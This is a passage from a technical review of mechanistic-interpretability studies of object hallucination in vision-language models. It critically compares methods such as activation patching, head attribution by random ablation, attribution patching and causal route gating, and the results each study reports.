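| PaliGemma 2 3B | 91.7 | 32.4 | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 93.0 | 44.6 | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

To find the heads, they kept only the images for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. They then copied each head's output at the last token from one run into the other, in both directions. With $\Delta$ as the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", the restoration score is

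$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}} .$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is +3 in the "usually" run and −5 in the "here" run. If copying a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers $\Delta$ to +1, the score is (1 − 3)/(−5 − 3), or 0.25, which means the head accounts for a quarter of the difference between the runs.

Each head gets one such score per direction. Lietzow and colleagues plotted the pairs, found the line along which the heads differ most, and selected those more than two standard deviations from the average. This left 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, including the ones that oppose the copied answer. Nearly all were in the second half of the network. The cutoff largely guarantees the sparsity they report, because 4.6% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie beyond two standard deviations. Better evidence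 of sparsity is that removing fewer than 4% of the heads changes most of the answers from memory.

The effect of removing a single head varies by model. In PaliGemma 2 3B, removing L15H7 alone changed 58.7% of the memory answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head changed at most 9.4%. Of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed, 85.5% didn't change when any one head was removed alone, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

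The heads aren't specific to colors. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on 42 odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, that Ortu, Jin and colleagues had collected for *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, their study of conflicts between memory and image. The new search found 66 of the 74 heads again. Removing the heads it selected changed 38% to 59% of the answers from memory and 4% to 14% of those from the image, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes.

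It is less certain that these heads retrieve the memory. The two runs differ only in the question, so a head that passes on the instruction to ignore the picture would score just as highly as one that supplies "red". Without such a head, the model would answer the wrong question and say "blue". Most of the selected heads seem to work like this, because their outputs don't favor either color word. Only a few late heads write the color directly. When the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the image, removing the heads they found changed up to 40.6% of the answers from the image, so removing heads doesn't always leave these answers so intact. A control with random heads would also have helped to show that "blue" isn't simply what the model says when any heads are removed.

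### A memory is not a false prompt

Lietzow and colleagues found heads much later in the network than Rudman and colleagues did, but the experimental designs exaggerate this difference. Lietzow and colleagues changed a head's output only at the last token, where a layer-0 head can do little more than pass on raw input. Rudman and colleagues changed it at every token, so their method could also find heads that read "4" near the start of the computation. The two studies also used different models. Still, later heads make sense for knowledge about strawberries, because the model has to recognize the object before it can retrieve its usual color.

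A clearer difference is that, with more than four objects, the models usually followed a false number in the prompt over the image. When the image conflicted with what they had learned in training, they usually followed the image, even if the question asked for what they had learned. A general preference for language over vision is therefore a misleading explanation for both results.

The heads also differ in whether they cause an error. Rudman and colleagues' heads make the model say something false about the image. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, "red" is the correct answer, and removing the heads makes the model answer incorrectly. To connect these heads with hallucination, one would have to show that they also make the model call the blue strawberry red when the user asks about the picture.

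An invented bench is closer to the memory case, because it probably comes from what the model has learned about people sitting down. But nothing in the photograph contradicts "bench" as directly as the strawberry's blue surface contradicts "red", because the image tokens only show other things. Memory may therefore mislead the model more easily about absent objects than about colors, which would explain why LLaVA-1.5 accepts so many plausible objects that aren't there.

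## Corrupting the image and restoring one component at a time

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of five VLMs that lead to a false "yes" on POPE's adversarial questions, which are about absent objects that suit the scene. They corrupted the image, left the question unchanged, and then restored one part of the computation at a time. The MACI team and Lietzow and colleagues had changed the question instead of the image.

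The experiment restored whole attention sublayers and whole MLPs, so its results don't identify single heads. Within a sublayer, a head that drives hallucination can cancel one that resists it. The experiment measured the choice between "yes" and "no" rather than scoring an object word like "bench".

### Three runs for each question

In the clean run, the model answers using the original photograph. In the corrupted run, random noise is added to every image token before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of the token values. Accuracy then falls to about 50%. The third run repeats the corrupted one, but replaces one component's output with its output from the clean run.

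Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one. If the photograph has no bench, this is "no" minus "yes". The indirect effect of a component and the total effect of the image are

$$\text{IE}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}},\qquad \text{TE}=\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}} .$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is +3.0 in the clean run, +0.2 in the corrupted run and +0.9 after the restoration. The indirect effect is 0.7 and the total effect is 2.8, so restoring this component alone recovers a quarter of the drop in $\Delta$ caused by the noise.

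Like any patching method, this one misses components that do the same thing in both runs. It would therefore miss a head that favors "yes" for every question about benches regardless of the image, which is a problem for a study that attributes hallucination to language priors.

The noise level comes from work on text models, where *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares it with swapping in a related word. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) warns that such noise can give illusory results and uses pairs of related images instead. Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hallucinations Live*, kept the noise but adjusted it for each model until noisy and clean image tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If the token values average near zero, noise of three standard deviations gives

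$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3^2}}\approx 0.32,$$

and 1.7 standard deviations would be enough for 0.5. Liu and colleagues' noise is therefore on the heavy side. It reliably removes the image, but the restored component then has to work among activations unlike any the model met in training. An accuracy of 50% also doesn't show which way the noise tilts the model, because answering "yes" every time or "no" every time would give the same figure.

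### Sorting components by right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 adversarial questions per model and split the samples by the clean run's answer. They assigned components with a larger effect when the model correctly said "no" to the "visual grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect when it hallucinated to the "hallucination pathway". They included a component only if its effect differed significantly between the two groups, by at least 0.3 standard deviations.

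| Model | All components | Grounding | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 |

Between 26 and 48 components passed, which is 36% of the total in Qwen3-VL and 75% in LLaVA-1.6. These are not small circuits.

Hallucination components lie mostly in early layers and at the two ends of the network, and grounding components in the middle to late layers. The strongest grounding components in Llama and Qwen3-VL are exceptions. Llama's is the attention in layer 3, which makes sense because layer 3 is one of the eight layers where the model receives the image. Qwen3-VL's is the MLP in layer 0, which is harder to interpret. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case in a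 vision encoder, where restoring one MLP seemed to repair almost everything. That MLP supplied most of its block's output, so restoring it may simply have restored the whole visual signal.

The evidence that all five models share this layout is weak. Liu and colleagues compared four of them in pairs and found no significant difference in where the two kinds of component lie, but there are so few components that the test could easily miss a difference. The models' layer-by-layer profiles barely correlate (at most 0.33 in absolute value), and the two InternVL3 models resemble each other no more than unrelated models do.

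Some of the "hallucinations" were probably correct answers. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked POPE's labels by hand. Of the adversarial objects that POPE counts as absent, 2.2% were in the image and another 7.3% were ambiguous, such as a bear when the image shows a teddy bear. The models in the sorting experiment hallucinated at rates of 12.6% to 15.9%. If a model said "yes" to all of the mislabelled objects and half of the ambiguous ones, these would make up about two fifths of its recorded hallucinations.

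### A change of sign that the sorting helps to produce

Liu and colleagues' main finding concerns the average indirect effects of the two pathways, which they measured on a further 400 questions per model.

| Model | Grounding, correct answers | Grounding, hallucinated | Hallucination, correct answers | Hallucination, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.59 | −1.08 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
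| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.83 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.67 | −0.28 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

In every model, restoring a grounding component helps the correct answer on one group of questions and hurts it on the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that when a model hallucinates, the grounding components still carry a strong visual signal, but that the model's language bias has redirected it toward the false answer.

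Much of this follows from how they sorted the questions. The clean run's $\Delta$ is positive on every correct answer and negative on every hallucinated one, by definition. Suppose a component always brings back the same share $a$ of the image's total effect:

$$\text{IE}=a\,(\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

In the earlier example, where $a$ was a quarter, the effect was +0.7. If the model instead hallucinates on a question, with $\Delta$ at −1.8 in the clean run and again +0.2 in the corrupted one, the same component has an effect of −0.5. Its role is the same in both cases, since it passes on a quarter of the photograph's effect on $\Delta$.

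Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a clean activation pulls the model toward its clean answer. Their further claim, that the content of these components has been redirected, would need evidence that the components behave differently in the two groups. One could test this by dividing each average by the total effect in the same group and comparing the shares. The averages that change sign haven't been divided this way, and the paper doesn't give the total effects needed to do so.

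A second analysis has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads off a provisional answer after each layer, and found that in four of the five models, grounding layers raise the correct answer's score on correct samples and lower it on hallucinated ones. But the final $\Delta$ is its starting value plus the change at each layer, and its sign determines which group a sample belongs to. The layers that contribute most will therefore tend to show this reversal whatever they encode. Mislabelled questions add to this reversal. If the model correctly notices a chair that the annotators missed, restoring real visual information counts as a negative effect.

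The negative effects suggest that the real photograph makes the model more likely to answer "yes" than noise does. A prior based on the question alone would not produce this difference, because the question is identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Something in the picture, perhaps the woman's posture, contributes to the hallucinated bench.

The hallucination components have a larger indirect effect during hallucination, but they do not necessarily promote it, because a larger indirect effect means more help for the correct answer. In four models, restoring these components moves the answer slightly toward "no" on average on hallucinated samples and toward "yes" on correct ones. They seem to oppose whichever answer the model gave, like the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. InternVL3-8B is the only model in which they lean toward "yes" in both groups. The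 case for calling them a hallucination pathway therefore depends on the effect of suppressing them.

### Restoring a whole pathway together

To see whether components duplicate each other, Liu and colleagues restored a whole pathway at once and compared the joint effect with the single ones:

$$\frac{|\text{IE}(\text{all together})|}{\sum_i |\text{IE}(C_i)|}.$$

If ten components carry copies of the same information, restoring all ten has little more effect than restoring one, and the ratio is far below 1. Across five models, two pathways and two groups of questions, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, with a mean of 0.32. The paper interprets this as strong redundancy.

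The ratio can also be low without any redundancy, because the denominator uses the effects' absolute values. Two independent components with effects of +1 and −1 have a joint effect of 0 and so a ratio of 0. If effects of equal size add up and a fraction $f$ of them is positive, the ratio is $|2f-1|$. Liu and colleagues report $f$ for all 20 combinations, and $|2f-1|$ averages 0.33 across them. Components with no overlap could therefore produce about the observed mean ratio.

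This benchmark is rough, since real effects differ in size and the match is poor for some individual combinations. For grounding components on correct answers, it predicts a ratio of 0.42, but the measured ratio averages 0.31, so some components may overlap. Overlap would not necessarily mean that the components are copies of each other, because components in a chain each get credit for the same effect, as in the MACI experiment.

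Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, have a cleaner way to detect copies. They degraded images with blur, noise or low light, then restored either all the image tokens or all the text tokens after them at a given layer. Restoring the image tokens stops working beyond a certain depth, while restoring the text tokens works increasingly well with depth. The layers where either set is enough on its own must hold the information twice. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise recovered correct answers from text tokens alone when the image input was pure noise. These results show redundancy between image and text positions, which is different from redundancy among the components of a pathway.

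### Fewer false "yes" answers, and fewer true ones

For a more direct test, Liu and colleagues left the image intact and scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components, to a quarter of their original size in Qwen3-VL and half in the other models. They chose the settings using 100 adversarial questions and reported results on 400 others. In LLaVA-1.6, suppressing all 30 components lowered accuracy by nine points, so they suppressed only the ten strongest.

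The share of false "yes" answers fell by 40% in LLaVA-1.6 and by up to 76% in Llama, while accuracy dropped by at most two points. One can convert these results to counts if half of the questions concern absent objects, as in POPE as a whole.

| Model | False "yes" before | False "yes" after | True "yes" before | True "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21 of 250 | 10 | 212 of 250 | 196 |
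| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 10 of 200 | 6 | 164 of 200 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 46 of 250 | 11 | 220 of 250 | 184 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39 of 250 | 14 | 231 of 250 | 196 |
| InternVL3-14B | 31 of 200 | 18 | 183 of 200 | 169 |

(The percentages for three models give whole numbers only with 250 absent objects, which suggests that their figures cover all 500 questions, including the 100 used to choose the settings.)

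In LLaVA-1.6, the 40% reduction amounts to four questions. More importantly, every model lost at least as many correct "yes" answers as false ones. Llama stopped answering "yes" for 35 absent objects, but also for 36 that were present. Accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out.

A model that had merely become more reluctant to say "yes" would show the same pattern. Signal detection theory separates that reluctance from the ability to tell present objects from absent ones, which it measures as

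$$d'=z(\text{true "yes" rate})-z(\text{false "yes" rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. By these counts, $d'$ rises from 2.08 to 2.34 in Llama and falls from 2.44 to 2.38 in InternVL3-8B, and no model changes by more than 0.26. With a few hundred questions, differences of that size could be chance. The suppression mainly shifted the balance between "yes" and "no".

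The random control fits this account. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen components raised the rate of false "yes" answers by 0.7 to 7.2 points in the three models tested, averaged over five draws. General disruption therefore doesn't explain the drop, and the chosen components support "yes" in particular. The control can't show that they support false "yes" answers more than true ones.

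Liu and colleagues also set the grounding components to zero. This reduced accuracy to about 50% in all five models, which they contrast with the small loss from suppressing the hallucination pathway. The comparison is uneven because they zeroed the grounding pathway but only weakened the hallucination pathway. When they halved the grounding components, accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value. In InternVL3-14B, false "yes" answers fell from 10 to 4 of 50 and accuracy rose from 87% to 89%. In this small sample, weakening the grounding pathway reduced hallucination without lowering accuracy, which is the effect that weakening the hallucination pathway was supposed to have.

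When Hegde and colleagues switched off the attention in layer 0 of a VLM called Liquid, its share of "yes" answers on POPE fell from 78% to zero, and its captions came out empty. They therefore count an intervention as a real improvement only if the model's preference for "yes" still varies between images and remains clearly higher for objects in the image than for objects that aren't.

They also tested captions, which Liu and colleagues did not. In VILA-U, a VLM that turns images into a fixed vocabulary of visual codes, removing the layer-0 attention lowered CHAIRi from 10.3% to 7.1%. Cutting the original captions to the same lengths lowered it only to 9.5%, so shorter captions account for less than a third of the drop. A decoding method that did better on POPE lowered CHAIRi only to 9.9%, so here too POPE's yes/no questions are a poor guide to hallucination in captions. The VILA-U result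 also doesn't carry over to LLaVA-1.6, where the same ablation changed POPE accuracy by less than a point.

### From objects to relations and attributes

Liu and colleagues tested the suppression on AMBER, a benchmark with questions about objects, their attributes and their relations, using the same components and settings as before. With 400 questions per type, relation errors fell by 36% in Qwen3-VL (about 66 fewer errors), 39% in InternVL3-8B (about 63) and 47% in Llama (about 26). LLaVA-1.6 improved by only 6%, and InternVL3-14B got slightly worse. Attribute errors fell by 23% in Llama and 17% in InternVL3-8B, with little or no improvement in the other three models.

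Liu and colleagues infer that relation errors share much of their circuitry with object errors, and that attribute errors are partly separate. However, they used only questions whose correct answer is "no", so any change that made the model say "no" more often would raise its score. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had computed accuracy over all questions so that models could not score well by answering "no" every time. The benchmark's relation questions also cover only whether two objects are in direct contact.

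The difference between relations and attributes still needs an explanation. A general shift toward "no" changes an answer only where the logit for "yes" was slightly higher. If the models were more confident in their wrong answers about attributes than about relations, the same shift would fix fewer of them, even if the same circuits produced both kinds of error. Comparing the logit differences before the suppression would test this.

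### Which components carry the object

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, had earlier restored components under noise in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They used 500 COCO images and asked only about objects that were present. They measured the share of the lost probability of "yes" that each restoration recovered. They restored each component at one group of tokens at a time, such as the image tokens that show the object, the object's name in the question, or the last token.

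The attention sublayers in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Around layer 15, the last token's attention to the object's image tokens and to its name in the question rose sharply. The MLPs had an effect first at the object's image tokens, then at its name, and in the deeper layers at the last token. Li and colleagues infer that the model encodes the object where it appears in the image, links it to its name, and then gathers the result to produce the answer.

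Both studies place the components that support correct answers largely in the middle and later layers, but they disagree about which type of component matters most. Liu and colleagues list the three strongest grounding components for each of five models, and 13 of the 15 are MLPs. Li and colleagues give the central role to attention at the last token. The studies' designs may explain some of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues restored each component as a whole, so an MLP's measured effect combines its processing of the image, the question and the answer, which Li and colleagues separated.

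The choice of question set also affects what a component appears to do. An attention sublayer might push the model toward "yes" whenever the image is clear, whether or not the object is there. Restoring it would bring back the correct answer when the object is present, making the sublayer appear to carry object information, but would favor the false answer when the object is absent, making it look like a cause of hallucination. Testing the same model on both kinds of question would distinguish a component that detects the object from one that favors "yes" regardless.

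Li and colleagues tested their findings by adding the outputs of three important middle layers a second time in later layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 79.0% to 85.2%, and CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 34.6%. Recall rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%, and captions did not get shorter, so in this test the model did not hallucinate less by leaving out real objects.

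This supports the choice of layers more than the ranking of components. Using only the first ten layers didn't improve accuracy, and using only the last ten improved it little. But the method reached 84.9% with attention outputs alone, 85.1% with MLP outputs alone, and 84.4% without weighting the layers by their measured effects. It also works by strengthening the information the model has gathered about the image, which may not affect whatever produced a false "bench".

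## Estimating the effects of many heads at once

Restoring a whole sublayer can't separate the effects of the heads inside it, but testing heads one at a time can miss those whose effects other heads can replace. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran into the second problem with LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They asked the model to name the main object in a photograph, such as a dog, in a single word. They measured how far the logit of "dog" fell when they blocked one head at a time from attending to the photograph, and compared this with the fall when they blocked every head. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the full fall.

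The effects may be this small because the model adds up contributions from many heads, as an equal share for each of the 1,024 heads would be only 0.1%. Alternatively, several heads may have the same function, so that when one is removed, the others compensate. Adding up all the single-head effects would help to distinguish these explanations, because the total should be about 100% if the contributions are additive and less if heads compensate for each other. Kim and colleagues suspected compensation and switched to a method that removes many heads together.

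### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose that two heads both promote "dog" and that either one is enough for the full score. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for an intact head and 0 for a removed one. The score is then

$$\pi=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2,$$

which is 1 if at least one head is intact and 0 if both are gone. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time finds two heads with no effect.

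Now suppose the experimenter removes each head with probability one half. When the first head is intact, the score is always 1. When it is missing, the score depends on whether the second head is intact, and averages 0.5. A linear regression of the score on $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore gives each head a coefficient of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Heads that have to work together cause the reverse problem. If the score is $x_1x_2$, removing either head lowers it from 1 to 0, so each head seems responsible for the whole score. The table compares the two cases.

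| Measurement | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one head | 0 | 1 |
| Regression, half of the heads removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression, three quarters removed | 0.75 | 0.25 |

These numbers measure different effects of the same head. Removing one head measures how much the intact model depends on it, while the regression measures how much the head adds, on average, to a model that has lost many others. Removing more heads at once raises the regression's estimates for heads that have a backup, relative to heads that need a partner.

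Real backups usually fall somewhere in between. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. L10H6 is a known backup for the heads that copy this name into the answer. In the intact model, it already attends to the name with a weight of 0.29, but its direct contribution to the right name over the wrong one is only 0.07. Removing the main copying heads raises that contribution to 0.21. L10H6's weights stay the same, but the removal changes its input and therefore its output.

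### Removing three quarters of the heads at random

Kim and colleagues call their method head attribution. For each photograph, they ran the model 10,000 times and blocked a different random 75% of the heads each time. To block a head, they replaced its keys and values at the image tokens with averages over 100 COCO images. A blocked head could still attend to the text as usual, but it received no information specific to the photograph.

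They rescaled the logit of the right word so that it was 0 with every head blocked and 1 with every head intact. If $x$ records which heads are intact in a run, the rescaled logit is

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\text{logit}(x)-\text{logit}(\text{all blocked})}{\text{logit}(\text{all intact})-\text{logit}(\text{all blocked})}.$$

They then fitted a linear model to 8,000 of the runs,

$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_h\theta_h x_h,$$

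using a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the estimated contribution of head $h$ for this photograph. A value of 0.04 means that having the head intact raised the score by 4% of the image's total effect, averaged over the random combinations of other heads.

On the remaining 2,000 runs, the linear model predicted the score well. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it explained 82% of the variation ($R^2=0.82$), and the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91. Across all ten VLMs that Kim and colleagues tested, $R^2$ ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 and the correlation from 0.88 to 0.96.

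The coefficients can summarize the runs well even when the heads don't act independently, so a good fit doesn't measure how much the heads duplicate each other. The two interchangeable heads above are complete copies of each other, yet $R^2$ is 0.86 when three quarters of heads are removed.

Two further tests address that more directly. Starting with every head blocked, Kim and colleagues switched heads back on in order of their coefficients. Faithfulness is the score with only the chosen heads on, and they counted how many heads it took to exceed 0.8. Completeness is the score with only the chosen heads off, and they counted how many it took to fall below 0.2. Ranking by coefficient required fewer heads on both tests than ranking at random, by image attention or by single ablation.

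Reaching the completeness threshold took many more heads than reaching the faithfulness threshold, and the gap widened in larger models. This is good evidence that heads can substitute for each other. If their contributions added up, removing heads that supplied more than 80% of the score would leave less than 20%, so the same number of heads would meet both thresholds. When two heads are interchangeable, either one is enough to restore the score, but both must be removed before it falls. The joint-effect ratio that Liu and colleagues used is harder to interpret because components that cancel each other can also lower it.

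The comparison with single ablation is somewhat uneven, because the faithfulness test starts with every head blocked, which is much closer to the conditions of the regression than to single ablation. But removing only a few heads would have little measurable effect, since even blocking 400 random heads from attending to the image barely affected Qwen3-VL-8B in Kadir and Sonntag's masking test. Kim and colleagues also found that their method worked better when they removed more than half of the heads.

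The coefficients were stable across nine rewordings of the question, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91 to the originals. The important heads lay mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every photograph, others only for certain kinds of object.

### From a real dog to an invented bench

The model gave the right answer for all 200 photographs in the main experiment, so the coefficients describe how a model names an object that is there. Nobody seems to have published an extension of the method to hallucinated objects yet.

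Estimating the effects of many heads at once would probably find heads that single-head ablation misses, since ablating heads one at a time missed most of the effect in Lietzow and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qian and colleagues also conclude that hallucinations don't come from a single causal path.

Such an experiment could keep the caption fixed up to "sitting on a" and record the logit of "bench" minus that of "wall" while switching off random sets of heads. However, Kim and colleagues block only what a head takes from the image, so a head that gets "bench" from the words "sitting on a" would be unaffected by the blocking, and its coefficient would be about zero. The experiment would instead need to replace each head's whole output with an average, or switch its image and text inputs off separately.

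The rescaling would also cause trouble because it divides by the amount that the photograph adds to the logit. That makes sense for a dog in plain view, but for a bench that isn't there, the photograph may add almost nothing or even lower the logit, and dividing by a number near zero would make the coefficients very large. The raw logit difference would be safer.

The researcher would then run the regression on grounded words at similar points in the captions and look for heads that matter only for the hallucinated ones. Photographs with a real bench would be a useful comparison, because Kim and colleagues found that a model uses similar heads whenever it names the same kind of object. If the model used the same heads to name a bench that isn't there as to name a real one, a list of special hallucination heads would make little sense.

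Head attribution needs a large but manageable amount of compute. It took about 0.81 GPU hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B. One run on a fixed caption gives the logits of all its object words, so the roughly 260 captions with a hallucinated object in Yang and colleagues' 500-image test would take about 210 GPU hours, or somewhat more because captions are longer than a one-word answer.

### Reading off what a head adds to the word

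A much cheaper estimate comes from a single ordinary run. The model gets the logit of "bench" by comparing the final vector with the stored vector for that word, called its unembedding vector. One can make the same comparison with just the part of the final vector that a single head added. This is direct logit attribution:

$$\text{DLA}_h=\frac{o_h\cdot(u_{\text{bench}}-u_{\text{wall}})}{s}.$$

Here $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds at the last position, $u$ is a word's unembedding vector, and $s$ is the factor, treated as fixed, by which the model rescales the final vector. If a head adds 1.2 to the logit of "bench" and 0.9 to that of "wall", its score is 0.3. The scores of all heads and MLPs, plus the score of the stream's initial vector, add up exactly to the difference between the two logits.

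The method leaves out everything a head does through later layers. Like path patching to the output, it would miss a head that only carries "bench" from the question to the answer. It would probably also give a low score to L0H3, the top copying head in LLaVA-OneVision, because nearly the whole network comes after a head in the first layer. The method can also overestimate a head that adds a lot to "bench" if a later layer removes what the head added.

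Kim and colleagues' results show the limitation in a VLM. They took the five heads with the highest coefficients on a photograph and used the same projection to list the ten words that each head's output promoted most. For a photograph of a dog, L15H22 promoted "dog", "fetch" and "dogs". The regression ranked L14H26 second, but its list began with fragments such as "oga" and "heits", so a score for the word "dog" would probably have missed it.

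Backup heads cause a further problem, because their scores in an ordinary run don't show how much they can contribute when the main heads are missing. For example, L10H6 in GPT-2 small scores 0.07 in an ordinary run but can contribute three times as much without the main heads.

### One gradient instead of a thousand runs

Attribution patching does include the effects that pass through later layers. It approximates the result of activation patching. Take the photograph where the model writes "bench" and the one where it correctly writes "wall". Let $a_h$ be the head's output in the bench run, $a_h'$ its output in the wall run, and $M$ the logit of "bench" minus that of "wall". Then

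$$M(a_h')-M(a_h)\;\approx\;\nabla_{a_h}M\cdot(a_h'-a_h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{a_h}M$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes with the head's output. Multiplying it by the difference between the two outputs estimates the effect of the full swap, assuming $M$ changes linearly between them. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains that activation patching needs a separate run for each intervention, while attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. The paper used attribution patching to find the attention heads behind a multimodal model's internal features for spatial relations.

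The effect of a swap doesn't grow in a straight line if later layers respond non-linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$E=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{smaller terms},\qquad \delta=a_h'-a_h,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ and so measures how fast the gradient itself changes. They found that the error comes mainly from the rest of the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component they patched, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

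The estimates were compared with the results of real activation patching on 14 combinations of a text-only model and a task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error was largest on factual recall, at 42% to 69%, and was 15% to 22% on completing a sentence with the right name.

Attribution patching can rank heads more accurately than it estimates the sizes of their effects. In GPT-2 small, it recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads for the name task. However, it underestimated the effect of L4H11 by a factor of 4.4, which moved this head from 7th place to 27th, so ablating only a shortlist of the top 20 would have missed it.

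Zhang and Wang calculate the second-order term for heads whose estimates look unreliable. They flag a head when the ratio $|\delta^{\top}H\delta|/(2|\hat\Delta|)$ exceeds 0.3, where $\hat\Delta$ is the attribution patching estimate. The ratio for L4H11 was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. But the correction can overshoot. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only splitting the swap into several small steps brought the error down to 18%.

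In these tests, the two inputs usually differed in a single token or a name. Two photographs differ in all 576 image tokens, so the straight-line assumption may well be less accurate for a swap between the bench and the wall.

Even a perfect version of attribution patching would not solve the problem of backups. It estimates the effects of all heads in one calculation, but each estimate is for changing that head alone. With two interchangeable heads, the slope of the score with respect to the first is $1-x_2$, which is zero as long as the second is intact. The same holds with the heads swapped, so attribution patching, like single ablation, finds no effect for either head.

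### An image route and a text route in each head

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate two effects per head. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so they split it into the part from the image tokens (the "visual route") and the part from the text tokens (the "text route"). The split is exact, and removing one part leaves the attention weights on the other unchanged.

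For captions, the score $\ell$ is the log probability of the word the model is about to write. For yes/no questions, it is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The effects of the two routes are

$$\Delta^{\text{image}}=\ell-\ell_{\text{without image route}},\qquad \Delta^{\text{text}}=\ell-\ell_{\text{without text route}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose "bench" has a log probability of −0.7. Removing a certain head's image route raises it to −0.6, and removing the head's text route lowers it to −1.0. The image effect is then −0.1 and the text effect is +0.3, so the head's input from the photograph makes "bench" less likely, while its input from the text makes it more likely. Cheng and colleagues regard this pattern as the hallmark of hallucination. They also calculate a reliance index, which is the size of the image effect divided by the sum of both effects' sizes. Here it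 is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so the head depends mostly on text.

Removing both routes of every head for every word would take far too long. Cheng and colleagues therefore estimate the effects by multiplying each route's output by the gradient, which amounts to attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They checked the estimates against actual removal on 50 POPE questions, with 32 heads per question. The correlation was 0.90 for the image route and 0.86 for the text route, and the estimates had the right sign in 93.1% and 90.4% of cases, respectively. For heads picked at random, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.70.

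The method uses both signs to decide how to treat a head, so both need to be right. They were both right in 86.7% of cases, so the method would put about one head in eight into the wrong group. The check covered only yes/no questions, and the estimates could be more or less accurate for words in captions.

At each word, the intervention picks the heads with the lowest reliance index among those whose two routes disagree. It multiplies their text route by a factor between 0 and 0.5 if the text favors the word and the image opposes it, and by a factor between 0.5 and 1 if the image favors the word and the text opposes it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 34.2% and CHAIRi from 15.9% to 11.2%. Recall rose from 77.3% to 77.8% and the captions became slightly longer, so the drop in hallucination did not come from the model saying less.

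The method also improved POPE without simply pushing the model toward "no". If half of the questions concern objects that are present, the accuracy and F1 reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial questions imply that correct "yes" answers rose from 73% to 80%, while false ones fell from 15% to about 12%. (The paper's POPE figures contain at least one error. On the popular questions, an accuracy of 88.4% would require an F1 of at least 86.9, but the paper gives 86.5.)

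A further test, in which Cheng and colleagues treated each type of conflict separately, casts doubt on the explanation for these good results. Weakening the text route only in heads where the text favored the word and the image counted against it lowered CHAIRs to 34.7%. Weakening it only in heads where the image favored the word and the text counted against it lowered CHAIRs almost as much, to 35.2%.

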